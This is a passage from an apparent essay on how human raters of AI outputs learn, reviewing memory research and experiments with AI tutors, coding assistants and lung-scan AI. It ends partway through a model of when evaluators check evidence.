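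The benefit of generating answers rather than reading them is well established. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, puts it at 0.40 standard deviations, which means the average person who generated the answers would outscore about 66% of the people who read them. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, found almost the same benefit, 0.41, when people reconstructed parts of a text, for example by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. Reconstruction takes longer than reading, but the extra time did not explain the benefit. Schindler and Richter also note that in the earlier studies of words and sentences, the benefit was larger on tests more than a day later (0.64) than on immediate ones (0.41), which is encouraging if the aim is lasting skill.

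An evaluator generates an answer when she writes down her verdict and her reason before the assistant shows its own.

### Being tested

A test also makes people learn. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, showed this in two experiments with students at Washington University.

In the first experiment, 120 students spent seven minutes reading each of two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Separate groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week.

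| Final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after a practice test |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the passage recalled more of it after five minutes than students who took a practice test, but 14 percentage points less after two days and after a week. The rereaders had the advantage of seeing the whole passage again, while the tested students did not see it again and could recall only about 70% of it during the practice test. Testing must therefore help in some way other than giving students a second look at the material.

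The second experiment gave 180 students more rounds of reading or testing. Each student worked on one passage for four periods, either reading it every time, reading it three times and taking one test, or reading it once and taking three tests.

| | Four reading periods | Three reading periods, one test | One reading period, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times students read the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
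| Expected memory after a week (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recall after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Recall after 1 week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The students who read the passage 14 times were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. The second and third tests may have added little, as the difference between 56% and 61% could be due to chance. A reading period lasted five minutes and a test lasted ten, so the students who took three tests worked for 35 minutes, while those who only read worked for 20. The extra time could account for part of the gap in recall in this experiment, but not in the first one, where the times were equal.

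Many other studies have found the same benefit. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) and *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) both put the average at about half a standard deviation, the latter using data from 48,478 students. Why testing helps is less certain. The Bjorks argue that retrieving a memory changes it and makes it easier to retrieve again. Roediger and Karpicke add that taking a test rehearses exactly what the final test will require. Rowland concluded that no theory yet explained all the findings.

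That second explanation matters for evaluators because the students' final test had them recall the same passage in the same way as their practice test, while an evaluator has to judge claims she has never seen. Remembering more of a passage about sea otters is poor evidence that she could do that.

### Spacing and interleaving

*Spacing* means leaving gaps between practice sessions. The Bjorks argue that it works because retrieval strength falls during the gap, so the next session adds more storage strength. Baddeley and Longman found that British postal workers learned to type postcodes better when they spread their practice over more days. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Donovan and Radosevich put the average effect size of spacing at 0.46. Results in schools are less consistent for spacing than for testing, according to *Retrieval, distributed and interleaved practice in the classroom*, a review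 of 29 articles.

Professional raters get spaced practice without anyone planning it, because they come back to work every day. The order of the items within a day can still be a problem. A batch of claims that all share one flaw is convenient to prepare, but after the first few, raters know what to look for.

*Interleaving* means mixing different kinds of item instead of finishing one kind before starting the next. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected it to harm people who were learning from examples, since seeing similar examples together ought to make it easier to notice what they have in common. They tested this by teaching 120 students to recognise the styles of 12 little-known landscape painters:

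- The students saw six paintings by each artist, for three seconds each, with the artist's name below.
- For half of the artists, the six paintings came one after another. For the other half, they were mixed with paintings by other artists.
- After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students saw 48 new paintings and chose the artist from a list. After each choice, the computer gave them the correct answer.

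In the first round of 12 new paintings, before this feedback could help much, students identified 61% of the artists they had studied in mixed order and 35% of those they had studied in blocks. A second experiment, in which each student saw only one kind of order, gave almost the same result (59% and 36%).

On the test, 78% of the students did better with mixed order, but when asked afterward, 78% said that blocks had been at least as good. Kornell and Bjork suggest that seeing several paintings by one artist in a row made learning feel easy, and that the students judged the method by that feeling. Both researchers admit that they fell for the same illusion when they designed the experiment.

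Like these students, evaluators learn from examples and then have to classify new ones. This experiment is more relevant to them than Roediger and Karpicke's in that it tested people on new items, but less relevant in that the test began 15 seconds after the last painting and so can't show whether the skill lasted. A study by Rohrer and Taylor, which the Bjorks cite, tested students on new problems a week after practice. The students learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids, and those who had practised in mixed order solved 63% of the new problems, against 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time. A student working through a block of problems can keep using the same formula, but with mixed problems she has to work out which formula applies, as she will on the test.

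Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 59 studies of interleaving and found an average benefit of 0.42, with large differences between materials:

| Material | Benefit of mixed order |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Informative texts | No significant effect |
| Words | −0.39 (blocks were better) |

They attribute the pattern to where people direct their attention. Mixed order draws attention to differences between neighbouring items, so it helps when the categories look alike. Blocks draw attention to similarities, which helps when the members of a category have little visibly in common.

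It is hard to say which of these cases fits AI outputs. A sound claim and an unsupported one can look almost identical, which favours mixed order. But two claims with the same flaw may be about subjects as different as a sports drink and a reading app, which favours blocks. The results for texts are not encouraging, and they are also inconsistent. Mixing case descriptions helped people learn to tell mental disorders apart, but alternating between a text on the immune system and one on reproduction had no effect. Telling disorders apart is closer to what evaluators do.

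Students misjudge other kinds of practice too. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. If evaluators misjudge their own learning in the same way, a developer that lets them vote on which assistant to keep will probably end up with one that feels easy to use and teaches little.

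### Less frequent feedback

Giving people feedback only some of the time is the weakest item on the usual list of desirable difficulties. Robert Bjork's *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) includes it, and the explanation for it, the *guidance hypothesis*, sounds a lot like dependence. According to this hypothesis, when people learn how they did after every attempt, the feedback guides them through practice, and they do worse when it stops.

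The evidence does not support this. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, analysed 61 papers on physical skills with 2,228 participants. Less frequent feedback had no significant effect during practice or later. Most of the studies were too small to detect a moderate effect, so the result doesn't rule one out. An earlier review by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the predicted pattern only with certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. But they found that reducing feedback did no harm, and concluded that people don't need it after every attempt.

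This last finding is the useful one for developers, because verified answers are expensive and raters might learn nearly as well if they got them for only some of their items. Someone would have to test that on judgments, since throwing and tracking tasks are very different from checking evidence.

### When difficulty helps

Robert Bjork warns that many difficulties, perhaps most, are not desirable. Whether a difficulty is desirable depends partly on the learner, who must know enough to overcome it at least some of the time. Kornell and Bjork showed this with a word puzzle. Students had to find the one word that completes "___ cracker", "___ wood", "___ truck" and three similar phrases (the answer is "fire"). When the six phrases for each puzzle appeared together, students later remembered 34% of the answers. When the phrases were scattered among those of other puzzles, students remembered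 22%. Scattering had helped with paintings, but it did harm here because hardly anyone could solve the puzzles.

Trattner cites several studies in which people learned from unsuccessful attempts when the right answer or some instruction followed, though not always as much as from successful ones. An evaluator who misses the point about the athletes can still learn from the attempt if someone then explains the point to her.

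Beginners often do better with less difficulty. They learn well from *worked examples*, which are problems with every step of the solution written out, especially if they explain the steps to themselves. Without an example, they spend their effort guessing. As people gain experience, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, because the written steps repeat what they could do alone and get in the way of practice. Educational psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. It is compatible with the Bjorks' theory, since a task that is an undesirable difficulty for a beginner who can't yet attempt it may be a desirable one for her six months later. An assistant that withholds its answer from every rater will therefore suit some and frustrate others. A new rater should probably start with a few claims that an expert has analysed in full, and only then judge claims before seeing any help.

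The effort also has to go into the skill that the person needs. If a rater has to click through four menus to find the trial report, her work is slower and harder, but the extra effort only trains her to find reports. Less obviously, if the flawed claims in a practice set tend to be longer than the sound ones, raters can work hard and improve steadily by learning to judge claims by their length.

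Even an evaluator who has learned the right rule may not use it. Trattner cites research by Gick and Holyoak showing that people seldom notice, without a prompt, that a new case calls for a rule they already know. This is a reason for caution about the results on memory. Generating and retrieving the rule "check who took part" should help an evaluator remember it, but she also has to recognise the claims it applies to. Practice in mixed order is the only one of these difficulties that obviously trains this skill.

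### Is "desirable" circular?

If a difficulty counts as desirable only when it improves later performance, then "desirable difficulties improve later performance" is true by definition. A designer deciding whether to make raters write out their reasons would learn nothing from that claim.

The solution is to predict which difficulties will help, which McDaniel and Butler attempt in a framework that Schindler and Richter describe. A difficulty should help if it makes people think in a way that the later test requires and that the material does not already prompt. Stories, for example, lead readers to connect events but skim over the details. Filling in missing letters makes readers attend to single words, so it should improve their memory of a story. Informative texts draw more attention to individual facts than to the connections between them, so putting scrambled sentences in order should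 help more with those texts.

Several experiments found the predicted pattern, and others did not. Schindler and Richter's meta-analysis suggests that generation helps most when it adds a kind of thinking that the text doesn't already prompt. The attention account of interleaving makes similar predictions, including that blocked study should sometimes work better than interleaving, as it did with words.

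The idea of desirable difficulty offers some guidance, but it is less precise than the label suggests. Kornell and Bjork were experts in this research and still predicted the wrong result for paintings. Applied to rating, McDaniel and Butler's framework suggests that if an assistant already puts the key quotation next to the claim, having raters copy out the quotation adds work but no new kind of thinking. Having them state whom the claim is about might add a new kind. That is a reason to try the second task rather than the first, but only a delayed test without the assistant could show whether the added difficulty is desirable.

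### Judging without finding out

The students in Roediger and Karpicke's study learned from tests that gave no feedback. They had just read an accurate passage, so most of what they wrote down was true, and recalling it strengthened true memories. This result doesn't show that evaluators can do without feedback. An evaluator who wrongly accepts a claim is practising a mistake, and if nobody corrects her, the theory gives no reason to expect the practice to strengthen her good habits more than her bad ones.

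In another of Kornell and Bjork's experiments, 80 students studied the painters as before and then decided whether each new painting was by one of those artists or by an unfamiliar artist with a similar style. They got no feedback this time, and although they had practised under good conditions, their accuracy fell over the four rounds of the test. Kornell and Bjork's explanation is that students who wrongly accepted an unfamiliar artist's painting then adjusted their idea of the studied artist's style to fit it. In the earlier test, students received the correct answer after each choice, and their accuracy rose from round to round. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions, and tiredness could also have contributed to the fall.

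In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied biased judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for experience to produce real skill. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict the right answer, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Where either condition is missing, people may gain confidence without accuracy, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right.

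Checking claims against evidence meets the first condition reasonably well. If a claim is about different people from those in the trial, that is a warning sign whatever the topic. This sign may become less useful over time, because models trained on raters' verdicts will stop making the mistakes that raters catch.

Evaluators often lack the second condition. A rater submits her verdict and moves on to the next item without learning whether she was right. In many cases nobody could tell her, because the developer asked her in order to find out. In a debate, the judge's own decision determines who won, so she can't learn from the result whether she judged correctly.

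A developer might use agreement with other raters as a substitute, since it is cheap and immediate. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the majority was right on about 81% of sentences, so this feedback would usually be correct. It would fail on the errors that most raters share, which do the most damage in training. If 60% of raters accept the drink claim because the trial was randomised, the feedback will incorrectly mark the other 40%, who noticed the athletes, as wrong.

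## Experiments with AI tutors that withhold answers

Students with an AI tutor can find out at once whether they were right, which raters seldom can, but they can also get the tutor to do the exercise for them. Several research groups have therefore tried AI help that gives hints, asks questions or waits until the student has made an attempt. Their participants were students, trainees and paid volunteers, not professional evaluators. But unlike people who run sandwiching experiments, these researchers then took the AI away and tested what participants could do alone.

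### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 students access to tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. The students had four sessions of 90 minutes, which covered about 15% of a semester's maths. Each session had three parts:

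1. A teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems.
3. Students took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The classes differed only in how students practiced. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. Other classes had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that prompted GPT-4 to tutor students through the problem and follow their instructions carefully. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but prompted GPT-4 to ask for the student's own work first, give away as little as possible, and never provide the full solution.

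| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control classes. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control classes, or about 5 points out of 100. In a simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had preregistered, the loss was 3.5 points, or 11%.

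GPT Tutor avoided this harm and more than doubled students' practice scores, but on the exam half an hour later they did no better than students who had practiced with a textbook. In the pre-registered comparison they scored 0.6 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher, so a sizeable gain is unlikely. They also rated their own exam performance higher than the control students rated theirs.

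Withholding answers may not be the only reason GPT Tutor avoided the harm. Its prompt also contained correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to each, all written by teachers at the school. GPT Base had none of this, and when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor's students therefore got help that was more reliable as well as less complete, and GPT Tutor could correctly tell them whether their own answers were right.

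Bastani and colleagues argue that the harm came from copying, not from GPT Base's mistakes. GPT Base students mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. Where GPT Base often used a wrong method, students did worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors, however, may have lowered exam scores a little. In the same analysis, the predicted exam loss is 3.5 points on problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, compared with 5.4 overall, though the 3.5-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Copying probably caused most of the harm, but the mistakes may have added to it.

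Testing two more tutors would have settled the question: one that had the solutions and revealed them to students, and one that withheld answers without having the solutions.

### Correct answers on demand

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) later ran experiments with an assistant similar to the first of those tutors. They recruited 1,222 American adults online and gave some of them OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model's prompt included each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and get a correct reply.

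In the first experiment, people in the AI group worked on 12 fraction problems with the assistant, then lost access to it without warning and worked on three more alone. The control group did the same 15 problems without AI. The second experiment added a short pretest, and the third used reading comprehension. Participants could skip problems and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

| Problems after the AI was gone | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
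|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed many weak control participants but few weak AI users, because the assistant had solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, they used the pretest to decide whom to drop, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the safer estimate for fractions. The second experiment's difference in skipping could be due to chance.

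This assistant had the correct solutions, so the harm can occur without wrong answers. That supports the copying explanation of the Turkish results, though the participants here were adults in a session of about 15 minutes.

In all three experiments, the rise in skipping is about half as large as the fall in correct answers, so giving up could explain up to about half of that fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. It may be brief. Rani and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy minutes after people used their chatbot, and that fall seems to have been short-lived.

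At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant:

| | Number of people | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did much better than people who asked for answers, but about the same as people who had no AI, which repeats the Turkish pattern. These results can't show that asking for hints protected anyone, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the fraction problems, well above the control group. Since they didn't use the assistant, they were probably better at maths or more motivated from the start. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems,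 too few and too easy to distinguish good from very good participants reliably.

Participants saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. The control group therefore practised with reliable feedback, while the AI users, who submitted fewer wrong answers, saw fewer corrections. A rater working alone usually gets no corrections, so she may lose less by using an assistant.

### Programmers learning a new tool

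Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something similar to on-the-job learning. They paid 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once, which none of them had used. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half had a chat assistant that could write the entire solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. The 17% loss in Turkey was a relative fall, so this 17-point gap is much larger. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, yet their group still learned more.

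The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to an evaluator's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the person did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
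| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and self-selected, so they are mainly useful for generating hypotheses. The two highest scorers got complete solutions from the AI and then questioned them, so they learned even though the AI withheld nothing. The lowest scorers wrote code but left the checking to the AI, and they also took the longest. If a larger experiment confirmed this, it would count against assistants that do an evaluator's checking for her.

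Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants in the no-AI condition from using AI. About 35% of them used it in the first pilot, and about 25% did in the second, after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure that people worked without AI. A developer that tests its raters' unaided accuracy online would face the same problem, and if it doesn't monitor them, it may measure a chatbot's accuracy instead.

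### Help that waits for an attempt

Pupils on the British maths platform Eedi get help only after they answer a question wrongly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of different kinds of help with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Some pupils received a written hint about their specific mistake. Others had an online chat, and each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM was prompted to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message it drafted.

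| | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning because pupils answered a new question without help. Supervised LearnLM clearly outperformed written hints, but its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

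All three kinds of help came only after a mistake, and none was meant to give away the answer, so the trial can't show whether waiting or withholding is better than the alternatives. It also had no group without help, but an older experiment did. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems and found learning gains of 17% with help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. So AI help can teach more than unaided practice when the people practising alone have nothing else to learn from. The control students in Turkey had a teacher's examples, a textbook and notes, and were harder to outperform.

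The British tutors rewrote or edited about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. Their most common reason was pace. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and the pupils became frustrated and wanted to move on. Raters paid by the item would presumably lose patience even sooner.

Of the participants in these experiments, these 17 tutors most resemble professional evaluators, because they read AI drafts and decided whether each was good enough to send. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the drafts. One compared it to watching another teacher, but also admitted to being disappointed whenever a session came without AI suggestions. Nobody tested whether the tutors had become better at teaching or at spotting poor drafts, and the same tutor could plausibly have both learned from the AI and become dependent on it.

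*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether waiting helps by comparing deferred AI help with help on demand, using a task that resembles evaluation. Graduate students in an online data-science course saw a faulty program beside a correct one, looked for the mistakes, and wrote a hint for the person who had supposedly made them. One group worked alone, another could open a GPT-4 hint at any time, and the deferred group wrote their own hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised theirs.

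The deferred group produced the best hints. Only 12.5% of them failed to identify any of the mistakes, compared with 25% in the on-demand group and about 45% among students who worked alone. But the deferred group had read GPT-4's hint before they finished, so this was assisted performance. In both AI groups, students rarely found a mistake that GPT-4 had missed, even one as simple as rounding a result when the instructions said not to. About 39% of the deferred group made their hint worse in some way when they revised it, for example by giving away the solution.

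A test at the end of the course measured what students could do alone. Scores out of 10 averaged 5.70 for students who had worked alone, 5.67 for the deferred group and 4.75 for the on-demand group. This order is consistent with desirable difficulty, but the differences were not statistically significant. Of the 97 students, 62 took the test, partly because a misprint in the syllabus made it look optional. Singh and colleagues then excluded seven of the on-demand group to make the groups' earlier scores comparable, which left 20 students who had worked alone, 15 in the deferred group and 20 in the on-demand group. Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval for the deferred group's advantage over the on-demand group is wide, from roughly −0.3 to 2.1 points. The deferred group also lost the most students, 13 of its original 28, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

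Even a perfect test might have found little effect, because the students wrote only two hints in a four-week course and never learned how good their hints were. Waiting also took time, especially on the first hint, where the median student in the deferred group spent 28 minutes, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups. On the second hint, the gap narrowed to 13 minutes against 10.

### Trainees who learned from an AI's answers

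So far, AI help that gave people the answer has mostly left them worse at working alone. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Tool and tutor?*, which reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing lung cancer from scans. All the trainees heard a one-hour lecture, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then judged 30 new scans as benign or malignant. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the correct diagnoses.

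In the first experiment, with 336 trainees, half attended a workshop with cases annotated by an AI. The annotations were a green outline around the suspicious spot, the estimated probability of cancer, and seven features such as the spot's volume and location. The other half saw the same cases without annotations. Separately, trainees were randomly assigned to judge the 30 scans with or without the AI.

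| | Judged the scans alone | Judged the scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen annotated cases were 3.2 percentage points more accurate when they later worked alone (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. These trainees may have caught slightly fewer cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%), slightly better than even the group that had its help throughout.

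The second experiment, with 240 new trainees, produced a larger effect. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. Another had only a reduced version of the annotations in the workshop, with the outline and the probability but no list of features. A control group had no AI at any point. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged alone, the control group was right 77.8% of the time, the reduced-annotation group 82.4%, and the group that had just used the AI 87.7%.

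That last difference, 9.9 points (95% interval 6.0 to 13.8), amounts to about one and a half more correct scans out of 15. That is a large gain from 15 examples, but it was measured on one small set of scans that everyone judged in the same session, so the result needs repeating. This comparison matters most for evaluators because the control group practised on those first 15 scans without AI. As He and colleagues point out, the AI's predictions weren't verified feedback. Some were wrong, but trainees apparently still learned from comparing them with their own readings.

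They also didn't simply copy the AI. On the first 15 scans, they disagreed with it 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right.

### When several people make the same mistake

Developers often collect several ratings of an item and use the majority rating, which was more accurate than individual ratings in the study by Jain and colleagues. Voting helps only to the extent that raters make different mistakes, and training them all with the same AI could teach them to make the same ones.

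He and colleagues measured this with an index of common errors. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in her group also got it wrong, then averaged the counts. If she misjudged two scans, and five others misjudged the first and six misjudged the second, her score is 5.5. In the first experiment, the average was 47.1 for trainees who never had AI, 41.3 for those who had it only in the workshop, and 25.7 for those who had it only while judging the scans.

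These figures flatter the AI groups, because the index goes down whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if the mistakes are no more varied. The results of voting are easier to interpret. If three people are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 75.6% when p is 0.678. He and colleagues formed panels of three from the trainees in each group and compared their votes with this benchmark. These are the results for scans that people judged alone:

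| | One person | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Experiment 1: AI in workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Experiment 2: no AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Experiment 2: reduced AI in workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| Experiment 2: AI for first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is the accuracy that panels lose because their members share errors. He and colleagues call it the "dependence penalty", meaning that people's errors depend on one another, not that people depend on AI. Annotated workshop cases raised it from 5.1 to 6.4 points in the first experiment. Panels of these trainees were still 2.8 points more accurate than panels without AI training, though the annotations improved the vote slightly less than they improved individual accuracy.

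Voting helped trainees more if they had used the AI on the first 15 scans. Their panels got about two-thirds of the improvement expected if members' errors were independent, compared with less than half for the control group. He and colleagues suggest that annotated workshops teach everyone to look for the same things, whereas people who use the AI while they work compare its reading with their own and develop more individual judgment. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

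A small rise in shared errors can matter more among raters than in a hospital, because reward models learn consistent mistakes. Suppose a training course shows every rater the same annotated examples, and the unsupported claim in each one rests on a small trial. Raters may become more accurate on average but learn as a group to trust any large trial, including one that tested the wrong people. A developer that tracked only each rater's accuracy would count the course as a success. The index compares people only with one another, but a developer would also want to know whether raters share errors with the AI they are checking, because their job is to catch the AI's errors.

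### Help that teaches and help that replaces

Whether an AI gives the answer is a poor guide to whether it makes people more capable or more dependent. Users of GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, learned no more than students with a textbook, while users of the lung-scan AI improved even though it offered an answer every time. It seems to matter more whether people work through the material themselves once the answer is available.

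He and colleagues think their trainees did so because the scan stayed in view beside the prediction and because the most accurate 3% won about $29. The visible scan can't be the whole explanation, because the trainees only had to choose between "benign" and "malignant" and could have got 25 of 30 right by following the AI without looking at the scan. The prize is a more plausible reason for the effort, but every trainee could win it, so its effect is unknown. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of their answers, and most of those who used the AI just asked it for the answers.

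The kind of skill may also matter. A scan with the suspicious spot outlined and marked as probably malignant is a complete example of what the trainee has to learn, much like Kornell and Bjork's paintings with the artist's name underneath. The answer to an algebra problem leaves out the steps that lead to it, which are what the student has to learn. Judging a claim against evidence falls in between. The verdict "unsupported" beside the sports-drink claim teaches an evaluator little, but if the words "trained athletes" in the trial report are highlighted too, she has something closer to an annotated scan. If so, what an evaluator learns from an assistant would depend on whether its output shows the feature she must later find for herself. None of these experiments tested this on claims and evidence.

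These results also may not carry over to evaluators because most of the tutors had the correct solutions in their prompts. A developer can provide solutions for practice items with known answers, but not for the outputs it needs people to judge. The lung-scan experiments are more encouraging in this respect, because the AI had to make its predictions without being given the answers and was sometimes wrong.

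Almost all of the tests also came within minutes of practice, and none of these researchers measured delayed unaided accuracy in a way that settles the matter. Testing so soon could hide benefits as well as harm, as the five-minute test did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. GPT Tutor's students might have pulled ahead of or fallen behind the control classes a week after the exam.

Finally, nearly everyone who took these tests was learning something new. An evaluator who already asks who took part in a trial would probably gain less from annotated examples than the medical trainees did, because of the expertise reversal effect. She might also lose less from an assistant that simply gives its verdict, as long as she still reads the evidence before agreeing with it.

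## Checking the evidence and approving a verdict

When an evaluator submits the same verdict as her assistant, her answer doesn't show whether she read the evidence or only the verdict. Trattner built Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, around this difference. In his terms, she makes a *check* when she tries to work out whether the evidence meets the condition that decides the claim, before anyone explains the answer to her. For the sports-drink claim, that means asking whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about. If she looks up the participants, she has made a check even if she draws the wrong conclusion, whereas copying a correct verdict doesn't count as one.

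### Questions that a verdict doesn't answer

Suppose the assistant correctly reports that the evidence on the drink is insufficient. If the developer asks only for a verdict, the evaluator can pass on the assistant's answer without opening the trial report. Trattner calls such a task *copyable*. He contrasts it with asking the evaluator which of several given changes to the same trial would alter the right answer.

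- The researchers ran it in adults who do not exercise regularly.
- They ran it in younger trained athletes.
- It lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- They measured performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

The first option is correct, because a trial in people who don't exercise would support the claim. The evaluator can't tell this from the word "insufficient" and has to find out what is wrong with the evidence. That makes the question a *check-requiring task*, one that nobody can answer correctly by copying the AI's verdict, even when the verdict is right. The second option is for people who realise that the participants matter but not how, and choosing it counts as a failed check.

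The last two options belong to other rules. Trattner lists four common ways to claim more than the evidence supports: treating an association as a cause, extending a result to people whom nobody studied, treating a stand-in measure as the outcome that matters, and assuming that an effect holds for other doses, durations or settings. Each has a rule that detects it on any topic. To stop people from learning to answer "insufficient" every time, he also writes versions of the evidence that support or contradict the claim. In one, a trial in people who don't exercise finds that the drink made them perform worse, while a trial in athletes finds that it helped. The right response is to reject the claim, because only the first trial bears on it.

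What else is on the screen also affects whether the evaluator has to check the evidence to answer a question. If the assistant adds that the trial enrolled only athletes, she can pick the first option without looking at the trial. A designer who wants her to check therefore has to withhold the AI's reasoning as well as its verdict, or ask about something the reasoning doesn't cover. Even then, she can paste the question into a chatbot, or guess, and with four options a guess will be right about a quarter of the time.

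### From doubt to memory

Trattner's theory concerns practice in which a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant follows every claim and names the rule that decides it. He then links a person's trust in the assistant to that person's judgment months later.

The first link is perceived reliability. She starts from what the developer told her about the assistant and revises this as the explanations reveal which of its verdicts were right. Let ρ₀ be the reliability the developer stated, and κ the number of verdicts that this statement is worth to her. If m of the n verdicts so far proved right, then

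perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

The second link is the probability that she checks the evidence. Let T be 1 for a check-requiring task and 0 for a copyable one. Then

probability of a check = T + (1 − T) × h

where h lies between 0 and 1. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and rises with her confidence in her own judgment. When T is 1, h drops out of the equation, so her opinion of the assistant makes no difference.

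For a worked example, take the S-shaped curve that Trattner uses for h in his simulations, with values from within the ranges he tried:

h = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 10 × (1 − perceived reliability)))

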